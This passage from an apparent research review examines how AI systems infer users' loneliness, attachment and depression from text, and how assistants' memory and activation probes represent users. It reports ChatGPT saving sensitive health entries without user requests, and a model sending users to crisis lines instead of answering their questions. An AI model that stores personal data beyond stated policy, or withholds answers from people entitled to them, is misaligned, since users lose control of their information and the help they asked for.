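Asking people directly doesn't give a single answer either. Badal, Graham and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 80 residents of a retirement community in San Diego, whose average age was 83. The interviewers asked "Do you ever feel lonely, and if so, how often?" The residents also filled in the 20-item UCLA scale, which never uses the word "lonely", and Badal and colleagues counted a score above 40 as lonely. The percentages in their paper imply these numbers:

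| | Said they felt lonely | Said they did not |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA score above 40 | 19 | 11 |
| UCLA score of 40 or below | 17 | 33 |

More than a third of the residents with high scores said they weren't lonely. This may be partly because interviewers asked whether residents *ever* feel lonely, while the UCLA scale measures how often they have various experiences. Stigma may also contribute. Seven of the 29 men had a high score but denied being lonely, compared with four of the 51 women.

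This disagreement limits what any text model can achieve. Even a model that perfectly predicted whether residents will say they are lonely would look poor when judged against the UCLA scale, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 66%.

Badal and colleagues trained models on both criteria. When the criterion was what residents said, the best model had a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of 1.00. When it was UCLA scores, the figures were .57 and .89. They tested the models on only 16 people, a fifth of the residents, and reported the best of ten runs. A model would get the UCLA figures by correctly classifying four of seven lonely residents and eight of nine others.

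The first result is also less impressive because the models' most useful clue was whether the interviewer had asked, "Why do you think others may feel lonely?" Interviewers asked this only of residents who had just said that they weren't lonely. The models relied on the interviewer's questions, as models trained on Ellie's interviews did when detecting depression.

### When loneliness is measured

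Badal, Nebeker and colleagues (2021), in *Do Words Matter?*, avoided this shortcut by using a part of the interviews that dealt with relationships and didn't mention loneliness. Among the 84 residents with UCLA scores, their best model identified 24 of the 35 lonely ones and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 49, with an AUC of 0.75. The model also used facts such as age and education. The AUC is probably somewhat too high because the researchers kept whichever set of features worked best.

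Lonelier women used "we", "us" and "our" less (rank correlation −.31). The number of important relationships that residents mentioned was not reliably linked to loneliness, which again suggests that counting someone's contacts is a poor way to learn how that person feels about them.

The same models could also predict felt support to some extent, with an AUC of 0.72 on a questionnaire that asks, for example, how often a spouse makes the person feel loved and cared for. Prediction failed completely in Ding's study, which used different people, models and questionnaires. The text also differed, because the interviewers had asked these residents to describe their relationships and to say whether anyone fully understood them. As with personality, felt support seems to be much easier to infer when people have been asked about it.

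The signal was weaker in a larger sample of 310 older adults, whose telephone interviews Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech*. Their text model's predictions correlated with self-reported loneliness at .28, which is enough to identify which of two people was lonelier 59% of the time. Adding vocal features such as pitch and loudness raised the correlation only to .30. Lonelier people referred less to others (r = −.18) and expressed more uncertainty (r = .15).

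*Automatic Assessment of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Speech Analysis* reports a much higher correlation with loneliness scores, .76, and 95.6% accuracy in detecting high scores, from older adults' spoken answers to questions about daily life. Khandode and colleagues found a correlation of only .20 using voice features alone, so it would be unwise to expect .76 elsewhere. People also usually type to chatbots, and typed text has no pitch or volume.

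A model that accurately predicts loneliness scores might partly be predicting depression. *Head versus heart* compared the Facebook posts of 2,986 adults with their scores on three UCLA loneliness items and the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and found that the two scores correlated at .55. Of the 31 word categories linked to loneliness, 27 were also linked to depression. Use of words such as "I" and "me" correlated with loneliness at .10, but this link disappeared after controlling for depression. The correlation for words such as "we" and "our" weakened from −.12 to −.07, and the correlations for words used for thinking, hedging and drawing distinctions, such as "think", "may" and "but", fell from about .10 to about .06. Among equally depressed people, the lonelier ones therefore seem to write less about being with others and to use more of these thinking and hedging words, but both differences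 are tiny.

There is little evidence on how well large language models can infer measured loneliness from text. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) had language models fill in an eight-item UCLA scale on behalf of university students, but it gave them records of the students' smartphone use rather than text. Such records might help a model judge whether a student is around other people, but they can't help much with an item like "People are around me but not with me", which also asks whether the student feels connected to them. The closest test with text is the belonging questionnaire in Ding's study, where the correlation was .05.

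### Attachment style in ChatGPT logs

The evidence on attachment is even thinner. For *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 168 regular ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 a 12-item version of the Experiences in Close Relationships questionnaire, and obtained usable English chat logs from 105 people. To exclude pasted homework and code, they kept only messages of fewer than 20 words, which left 19,930. They calculated each person's average share of words in each of 80 LIWC categories and two sentiment scores, then correlated these with attachment anxiety and avoidance.

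People with more attachment anxiety used more emotional words, more pronouns referring to themselves and more language about the future. Wang and colleagues see this as a privacy risk, because someone could reveal their attachment style while asking for homework help.

The results are far from showing that a chatbot can identify a person's attachment style. Wang and colleagues looked for associations across the whole group and didn't use them to predict new people's scores. In a sample of 105, a correlation must reach about .19 to be statistically significant, and the threshold was higher after they corrected for testing so many categories. Weak true correlations reach that threshold only when chance inflates them, so a larger study would probably find smaller correlations.

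I-talk and emotional words aren't specific to attachment anxiety either. They are also associated with depression, anxiety and a general proneness to distress, so simple correlations with attachment anxiety can't show whether the chats reflect a fear of losing a partner or just a tendency to get upset. The length limit may also have removed the most revealing messages. It would have excluded the 37-word request to make a text to a boyfriend sound less needy.

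Labels such as "anxious" should also be read with caution. Wang and colleagues split their participants at the median score on each attachment dimension, which classed 56% of them as anxious or as both anxious and avoidant. A median split classes about half of any group as anxious, however secure its members are.

Psychologists also assess attachment from speech with the Adult Attachment Interview, in which people describe their childhood relationships with their parents. Trained coders consider how coherently people tell the story as well as what happened in it. This shows that language can reveal attachment when an interviewer spends an hour drawing it out. But the interview measures something different from a questionnaire about romantic partners, and even if a model scored interview transcripts well, a request for a recipe might contain no information about attachment.

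An attachment style is also different from attachment to a chatbot, which is a bond with one particular product. Wang and colleagues found that the two are related. Users with more attachment anxiety trusted ChatGPT more and were more emotionally engaged with it, for example finding it easier to share personal struggles with it than with people. Users with more avoidance trusted it less. But a company that inferred attachment anxiety from emotional use of its chatbot would misjudge a secure person who confides in it every night after a bereavement, or an anxious person who uses it only to fix spreadsheets.

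## Accuracy across populations, platforms and time

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from a narrow range of writers. Northeastern Global News' *Key biases in AI models used for detecting depression on social media* describes a review in which about 90% of studies relied on posts in English, mostly by people in the United States and Europe. Thirty-two studies used posts from X (formerly Twitter), 8 used Reddit and 7 used Facebook. A model that is accurate for these writers may be much less accurate for others, as happened in the best-documented case.

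### Mood mixed with age, gender and topic

People's words reflect their age, gender, dialect and topic as well as their mood, and depression is more common in some groups than in others. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites two American surveys that found depression nearly twice as common among women as among men. If 12% of the women and 6% of the men in an evenly split sample are depressed, a model that can only tell women's writing from men's, and scores every woman above every man, will have an AUC of 0.59 for depression. In the Facebook study of hospital patients, demographic characteristics alone gave an AUC of 0.57.

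Age can have the same effect. Tuck and colleagues note that major depression is less common among older people than among young adults, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising young adults' vocabulary.

Researchers can prevent this by comparing depressed people with others of the same age and gender. But matching doesn't show whether the model works equally well in every group, so they also have to test it on each group separately.

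### Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) studied 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, with the two groups matched on age and gender. About three-quarters were women. All participants filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their status updates.

Rai and colleagues found that I-talk (the use of first-person singular pronouns) rose with depression in their whole sample, as in earlier research. When they analyzed Black and White participants separately, the link appeared only among White participants. Black participants used more I-talk overall, and their use varied about as much as White participants' did, so a lack of variation can't explain the missing link.

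Results for negative emotions were more mixed. Rai and colleagues identified 23 clusters of negative words that were related to depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including clusters about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were related to depression only among White participants. The other 18 showed no significant difference between the groups, but this doesn't show that they indicate depression equally well in both.

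Rai and colleagues then trained models on one group at a time, with similar amounts of text, and tested each model on both groups. They did this once with word counts and topics and once with BERT. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores:

| Training group and method | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users, words and topics | .392 | .132 |
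| Black users, words and topics | .204 | .126 |
| White users, BERT | .347 | .104 |
| Black users, BERT | .161 | .058 |

A model with a correlation of .392 ranks two people in the right order 63% of the time, while one with a correlation of .132 does so 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about .31 to .47 and .04 to .22, so the difference between the groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

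The model trained entirely on Black users did no better on Black users (.126) than the model trained entirely on White users (.132). The amount of text wasn't the obstacle, since a similar amount was enough to reach .392 among White users. A much larger sample might reveal weaker patterns, but these results give little reason to think that the usual remedy for poor accuracy in a minority group, adding more of its members to the training data, would close the gap.

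Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questions the results because the model trained on Black users did better on White users (.204) than on Black users (.126), whereas models normally do best on people like those they were trained on. Wang also objects that the original paper omits details such as the size of the test sets. The published p-values are consistent with test sets of 434 people, however, and at that size the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .24). It could also be real, if White users' posts contain more evidence of depression for any model to find.

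Wang also argues that fine-tuning BERT would have worked better than using it unchanged. That may be true, but the unchanged version reached .347 on White users, so a weak method can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the posts might reveal less

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in words the study didn't examine or in tone and speed of speech. According to research they cite, European Americans tend to see the self as independent, whereas Black Americans may see it as both independent and bound up with others. I-talk might then be a poorer sign, among Black Americans, of the self-focus that psychologists associate with depression.

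The setting could also matter. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that Facebook is very public and that prejudice gives Black users more reason to keep mental illness out of their posts. Private messages or conversations with a therapist might reveal more. De Freitas offers no data on this, but the explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing public and private writing from the same people.

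Group differences also appear outside Facebook. *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (2025) found that the relationship between speech measures and some symptoms of psychosis differed between White participants and others. It found no such difference for hallucinations and suspiciousness.

Another possibility is that the questionnaire is at fault. In Gupta's *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*, the psychologist Ryan Boyd says that standard depression questionnaires may work poorly for some groups, such as Black men. A large British study, *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups*, found that among people with a history of depression, a short diagnostic interview was less likely to detect it in Black and Asian participants than in White ones. The odds of reporting prolonged sadness were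 also about 45% lower for Black participants.

Random error in the PHQ-9 is unlikely to explain the gap. By the reliability formula given earlier, error alone could reduce the correlation from .392 to .132 only if the PHQ-9 were about one-ninth as reliable for Black participants as for White ones. The same score more plausibly reflects different symptoms in the two groups. Someone whose score comes mostly from tiredness and poor sleep may have little reason to write about worthlessness.

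### Earlier findings on Twitter

Aguirre and colleagues had already found large differences between groups in two Twitter datasets, one with 950 users and the other with 2,800. Half the users in each had announced a diagnosis of depression. The table shows the F1 scores of the models they trained:

| Group | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| White women | .77 | .84 |
| Women of colour | .41 | .91 |
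| Men of colour | .76 | .45 |

Women of colour had the lowest score in one dataset and the highest in the other, even though the two datasets share some users. This suggests the scores for these groups depended on a few individuals. The training portion of the smaller dataset contained no Hispanic men, and Aguirre and colleagues had to combine Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one category.

Aguirre and colleagues inferred users' race and gender from their tweets and kept only users whom their program classified with more than 95% confidence. People whose writing didn't match the patterns the program used to identify their group could therefore be excluded or misclassified. Rai and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants directly.

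Aguirre and colleagues also tried training on equal numbers from each group. In the larger dataset, this reduced the gap between White men and men of colour from 38 points to 20. But the score for men of colour rose by only 3 points, to .48. Most of the reduction came from a 15-point fall in the score for White men, to .68, probably because balancing the groups left much less training data. A fairness measure based only on the gap would show an improvement, even though results barely changed for the men the model had served badly.

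### Another platform, another year

*Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) reports that models trained to detect depression on one platform were substantially less accurate on another. More recently, *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* compared several models on 19,800 posts and comments from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. The best, a version of BERT trained on discussions of mental health called MentalBERT, had an F1 of .918 when trained and tested on data from all three platforms combined. Accuracy again fell consistently when models were trained on one platform and tested on another.

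The effect of time is less consistent. In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) trained models on posts from one period and tested them on later posts. On one Twitter dataset, a model trained on posts from 2012–13 had an F1 of .746 on posts from the following year, but .699 on posts from two years after that. On a large Reddit dataset, a model trained on posts from 2013–14 scored .799 both on posts from the following year and on posts from 2017–18.

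One reason for a decline is that words change their meaning. Harrigian and Dredze measured this by finding the k words used most similarly to a given word w in each of two periods, and calculating how many appear on both lists:

S(w) = (number of words on both lists) / k

If "isolated" kept three of its ten nearest neighbours between 2019 and 2020, its stability would be .3. Using only stable words raised the Twitter model's score for the last period from .699 to .783. Other ways of trimming the vocabulary raised it to about .77, so most of the gain didn't depend on tracking changes in meaning.

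Changes in meaning matter more when researchers use a model to track depression over time. In August 2019, more posts contained "suicide" because people were discussing Jeffrey Epstein's death. In March 2020, "panic" often referred to shortages of toilet paper and "vulnerable" to people at medical risk from COVID-19. Harrigian and Dredze found that including a few words with unstable meanings could substantially change a model's estimate of the trend in depression during the pandemic, even when it made no noticeable difference to accuracy on older data. High accuracy on past posts is therefore weak evidence that a model will estimate depression correctly in an unusual month.

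### Language models across languages

Large language models learn from text in many languages, so they might be more accurate on new groups than a model trained on a few hundred Americans. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tested this by showing models two dialogues and asking which person was more severely depressed, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

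| Model | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 86% | 88% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 89% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 84% | 76% | 65% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 98% | 85% | 67% | 63% |

The first two models did almost as well in Bengali as in English, while the three small ones lost between 18 and 39 points. This matters for privacy as well as fairness, because small models are the easiest for people to run on their own devices. But the dialogues were generated from invented personas, and real people may express depression less clearly.

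Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested language models on eight datasets of real posts about depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. When given no examples, GPT-4o had F1 scores of .75 to .87 across the datasets, compared with .20 to .56 for Ministral, a small model. These scores can't show which languages are harder, because each dataset has its own posts and labelling rules. Experts labelled the posts in only four of the datasets.

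Raihan and colleagues also translated the posts into English and back, and report that accuracy fell by different amounts in different languages. Their tables don't show this for the two best models. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4o's F1 fell by exactly .07 on all eight datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly .06. It is hard to see why six languages would produce identical losses, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

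A model can also be about equally accurate in two languages but make different mistakes. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation, and asked them to choose one of four levels of depression. GPT-4o was right 45% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese. But it underestimated the severity of depression in 43 posts only in Chinese, compared with 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. The shift was largest for moderate and severe cases, which are the most important for a screening system to find.

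*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* also found that models rated depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, in English than in Chinese. According to the study, people show the same pattern. The models may have learned real cultural differences in how people talk about depression, but a bilingual user could still get a referral in one language and not in the other. Developers could set a separate threshold for each language, but to do it well they would need questionnaire scores from native speakers, because translated posts test only how a model reacts to Chinese and don't show how depressed Chinese speakers write.

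*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of patients in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam, who filled in the PHQ-8 and spoke about something they were looking forward to in the coming week. The models, all older ones such as BERT and GPT-2, had to identify who scored 10 or more. Balanced accuracy was mostly between 50% and 70%, which is unsurprising given the cheerful topic and recordings that averaged about 30 words.

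Perez-Toro and colleagues had far too few recordings to rank the languages by accuracy, with only about 31 in each test set. They conclude that accuracy was generally highest in English, but six of the seven models did better in Spanish than in English before they balanced the data by age and gender. After balancing, English led by about one point on average.

### Can these studies detect a difference?

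Small samples can exaggerate differences between groups or hide them. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. With one example in the prompt, the model's balanced accuracy was 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants. This reverses the order that Rai and colleagues found, and would fit De Freitas's view that Black people's depression is easier to detect when someone asks them about it in private.

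Only nine of the African American participants and three of the Hispanic participants were depressed. Changing the prediction for one depressed African American participant would move that group's balanced accuracy by almost 6 points. Junias and colleagues report highly significant differences between the groups, but their test treats 20 runs on the same people as independent evidence. The repeated runs show that the model is consistent, but they don't show that the result would hold for other people.

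Sample size also matters when researchers report that groups *don't* differ much. Peters, Cerf and Matz, whose chatbot probed for personality, found only marginal differences in accuracy between demographic groups. To see how large a difference they could have missed, convert each correlation to arctanh(r). The standard error of the difference between two groups is then

√(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

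where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose the true correlations were .39 in one group and .13 in the other, as in Rai's study. With 434 people in each group, researchers would almost certainly detect the difference. Each version of the personality chatbot had only about 190 users. If half of them were women, a comparison of women and men would detect a gap that large only 48% of the time. Even with all 566 users combined, the chance would be about 50% for a minority that made up a tenth of the sample.

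Accuracy may vary less across groups for personality inference than for depression detection. However, Peters and Matz's earlier study of Facebook posts found that predictions of several traits were more accurate for women and younger people.

### From public posts to assistant chats

People may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post publicly. De Freitas cites research suggesting that people find chatbots less judgmental, which could encourage them to disclose more. If so, models might detect depression more easily in chats with an assistant than on Facebook, including among Black users. But many chats are about spreadsheets or homework, and GPT-4 inferred personality poorly when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

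Accuracy on social media posts is a poor guide to accuracy on other text. Perez-Toro and colleagues cite F1 scores of .85 to .96 for fine-tuned models on social media posts, but .50 to .73 for zero-shot models on transcripts of people answering questions. The labels and methods also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the setting. To measure that effect, researchers would have to check inferences from the same people's posts, private messages and assistant chats against the same questionnaire scores.

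Assistant chats also contain text that the user didn't write, such as pasted homework and code. A length limit like the one in the attachment study is a crude filter, because people also paste short passages.

Text written by AI is harder to recognise than code. If the user who wanted to sound less needy pastes the assistant's draft back into the chat and asks for a shorter version, a program that counts pronouns in the user's messages would also count every "I" the assistant wrote. Researchers could measure this error by asking users to mark what they wrote themselves, then comparing predictions made with and without the rest of the text.

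## How an assistant builds and uses a picture of its user

Most of the studies so far asked a model for a judgement, such as a rating of someone's neuroticism, and compared it with the person's questionnaire score. People who want help with homework or travel plans don't ask an assistant to judge them, but it may still adjust its answers to the sort of person they seem to be, and it may keep notes about them for months. A user model is whatever the assistant represents or stores about its user.

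### Where a user model can exist

The simplest user model is the conversation itself. An assistant uses earlier messages when it writes a reply, so a remark about a quiet flat can affect an answer ten messages later. Without a memory feature, that effect ends with the conversation.

As the network processes those messages, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Some combinations of these numbers may correspond to properties of the user, such as age or mood. Users can't see activations, and outside researchers can generally study them only in models that anyone can download.

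With memory, the provider stores facts or summaries as text and supplies them to the model in later chats. Because it is stored as text, memory is the easiest kind of user model for people to read.

The provider can also run separate classifiers on messages, for example to detect when a user is in crisis. The results might not appear in the chat or the memory settings. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that turning memory off does not stop limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

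The message about the boyfriend who hadn't replied could affect all four. The assistant might answer more gently, its activations might reflect a guess that the writer is a young woman, its memory might record a recent move, and a classifier might score the message for distress.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property from a network's activations. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that uses probes to show people what a chatbot seems to assume about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. None of these is a psychological state, but researchers could use the same method to look for assumptions about loneliness.

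Chen and colleagues couldn't find enough real conversations with known user attributes to train their probes, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations instead. They told the models, for example, that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this.

They then ran each conversation through the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". At the last word of that sentence, each layer of the network produces 5,120 activations. The probe multiplies each activation x by a weight θ, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

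p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training the probe means choosing weights that give high probabilities for conversations labeled "male" and low ones for the rest. The language model doesn't change. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%, where the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and looked at what happened to the answers. A probe's weights define a direction, v, and adding a multiple of it to the activations makes the user look more "male" or more "highly educated" to the probe:

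new activations = old activations + N × v

The researchers used N = 8 and changed ten of the network's layers. For this step they trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, because these probes changed the answers more reliably. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers per question, using two contrasting values of the attribute. GPT-4 matched the answers to the correct values at least 93% of the time.

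Some of the changes affected content as well as style. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. In a later test, a participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set the same attribute to low, and received an eight-day itinerary.

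### What a probe's accuracy can show

The high accuracy of the probes is weaker evidence of a user model than it seems. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the words and short letter sequences in the same conversations, without using a language model. It did about as well as the probes:

| Attribute | Probe | Wording alone | Always choosing the commonest value | Answers changed as intended |
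|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 25% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% | 97% |

The models that wrote the conversations had instructions to make each attribute show, so the wording revealed it. Some of the clues also came from the models' writing habits rather than from the attribute. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama 2, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three attributes with data from both models.

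Chen and colleagues argued that the rise in accuracy in later layers showed the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. But later layers might only arrange the same clues in a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. Garg points out that none of this shows the model lacks a user model. Testing for one with a probe would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

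The last column of the table is better evidence because it shows that the answers depend on these directions in the network. It doesn't show how much the directions matter in an ordinary chat, where nobody changes the activations so strongly.

### A readable value can be wrong about the person

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while asking for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education matched their self-reports 78% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% for artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women, but this gap is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Most of them were students or researchers.

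One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. The probe's value was wrong about his gender, but it matched the answers he was getting, so it seemed to reflect how the network represented him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. A probe can therefore help explain an assistant's behaviour even when it is a poor source of information about the user.

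The same distinction applies to emotions. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that six language models' activations distinguish emotional from neutral text, even in clinical vignettes without emotion words. This signal appears in the early layers of all six models, while the distinction between eight particular emotions appears in later layers and depends on model size. The test texts were written vignettes, so the results concern emotion in a text and not the measured mood of a user. A network has to represent despair to understand "my sister is in despair", even though the writer isn't the person described as despairing.

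*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) used emotion labels from a language model, so its probes have the same weakness as depression classifiers trained on annotators' impressions. Even a perfect probe couldn't recover a feeling that a user's messages don't express, because the network computes its activations from those messages.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

The best evidence on memory comes from 80 ChatGPT users who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to researchers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference, 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues found 2,050 memory entries in the conversations of 65 of these users.

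ChatGPT saved only 84 of these entries, or 4%, after a message in which the user seemed to ask for one. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". The phrases they list are all English, and most of the participants lived in continental Europe, so the search may have missed some requests. The true share is still likely to be small.

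GPT-4o classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological content. This covers much more than moods or personality. The categories come from research on how people understand one another's minds, and include desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs, knowledge and perceptions. One entry counted because the user had compared their hair to a basket of bananas. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire, which could be a preference or a goal, and 16% recorded an intention.

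Roughly 150 entries recorded an emotion, which is only 14% of the psychological entries and about 7% of all entries. Some were very personal, such as one that began "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". That entry resembles an answer on a loneliness questionnaire, and the assistant could use it in every later chat.

GPT-4o also classified 7% of the 2,050 entries, or about 140, as containing what European law calls special-category data, most often about health. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these entries without a detected request.

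These labels are less reliable than the psychological ones. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time on the psychological categories but only 74% on the legal ones. Because special-category data is rare, that much disagreement could change the total considerably.

### Whether the memories were accurate

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. That figure is the average share of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's history. The average was 47% when they compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it.

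Matching words can't establish that a memory is true, since "my sister is lonely" and "user is lonely" share most of their words. The comparison with the full history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could count as support for a later one.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history:

| Judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
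| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

One weakly supported entry recorded that a user liked Nirvana, after the user asked for bands like Nirvana. Some of the apparently unsupported entries may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. But the 65 users averaged 32 entries each, so if 9% were poorly supported, a typical user would have about three.

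Even a faithful record of what someone wrote can be wrong about them, because people joke, exaggerate and ask questions on behalf of friends.

### How memory works in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory has changed since these users' entries were created. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024, and a year later added a background process called dreaming, which collects information from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new system built around that process in 2026. The system combines information from many conversations into a summary and revises it over time, rather than mostly adding separate notes during a chat. Dash's percentages therefore describe an older kind of memory, although some users can still switch back to it.

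OpenAI made the change partly because, as it acknowledges, saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect. The new system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a statement that the trip has happened. On OpenAI's own tests, accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. That still leaves many outdated answers, and OpenAI's examples involve trips and camera equipment, which are much easier to check than moods.

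Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, and memory is on by default for individual users. Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects by default, such as health, religious beliefs or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can choose to include these subjects, and will then see a notice each time Claude saves a memory about one.

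That rule should cover a diagnosis of depression, but it is less clear whether it covers loneliness or fear of a break-up. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory also includes information about the people in a user's life. An entry about a boyfriend who rarely replies could reveal a good deal about the user's state of mind without mentioning health.

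Gemini can draw on text that the user never wrote to an assistant. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets people in the United States with a paid Google AI plan connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history. Google advertises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced that memory of past chats would be on by default for British users.

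In November 2026 Google also began offering a page where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. The page is officially for American adults on a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the United States.

### How a user's emotions change the answers

TalkTuner showed that an assumed income or gender can change an answer. Other experiments have tested what happens when users disclose how they feel.

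Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer and trained five models on them. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

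The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew when users expressed sadness, from 6.8 points on plain questions to 11.9 points on the same questions with a sad statement attached. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. When users expressed emotions and also suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 points higher than the originals'.

Warmth may not have caused all these errors, because further training can damage a model whatever the tone of the replies it is trained on. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On the tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, their results average to a loss of 6.3 points with the original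 replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Both are close to the loss that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth.

But Ibrahim and colleagues had run a similar check, training two of their larger models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Larger models may lose less accuracy from such training, and Ibrahim and colleagues' training set was only about a tenth of the size. General damage from training also doesn't easily explain why sadness widened the gap while anger and happiness did not. The evidence that warm models do worse with sad users therefore seems stronger than the evidence that warmth makes models less accurate overall.

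Shi and colleagues also tested how emotional statements affect models without warmth training by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after each of 1,664 test questions. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Someone who mentions despair while asking about a drug dose may well need support in addition to the correct dose.

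Emotional remarks lowered medical accuracy in five of the six model versions, usually by 4 to 6 points, but raised scores on a test of honesty in all six. These are small, older models, so the effects may be much larger or smaller in current assistants.

### How a memory changes later answers

In these experiments the emotion was in the question, but memory can also bring in personal information that the question doesn't mention. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a plan for a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT recommends restaurants that take reservations over the city's food stalls, because its memory records that the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use details from memory to write its web searches.

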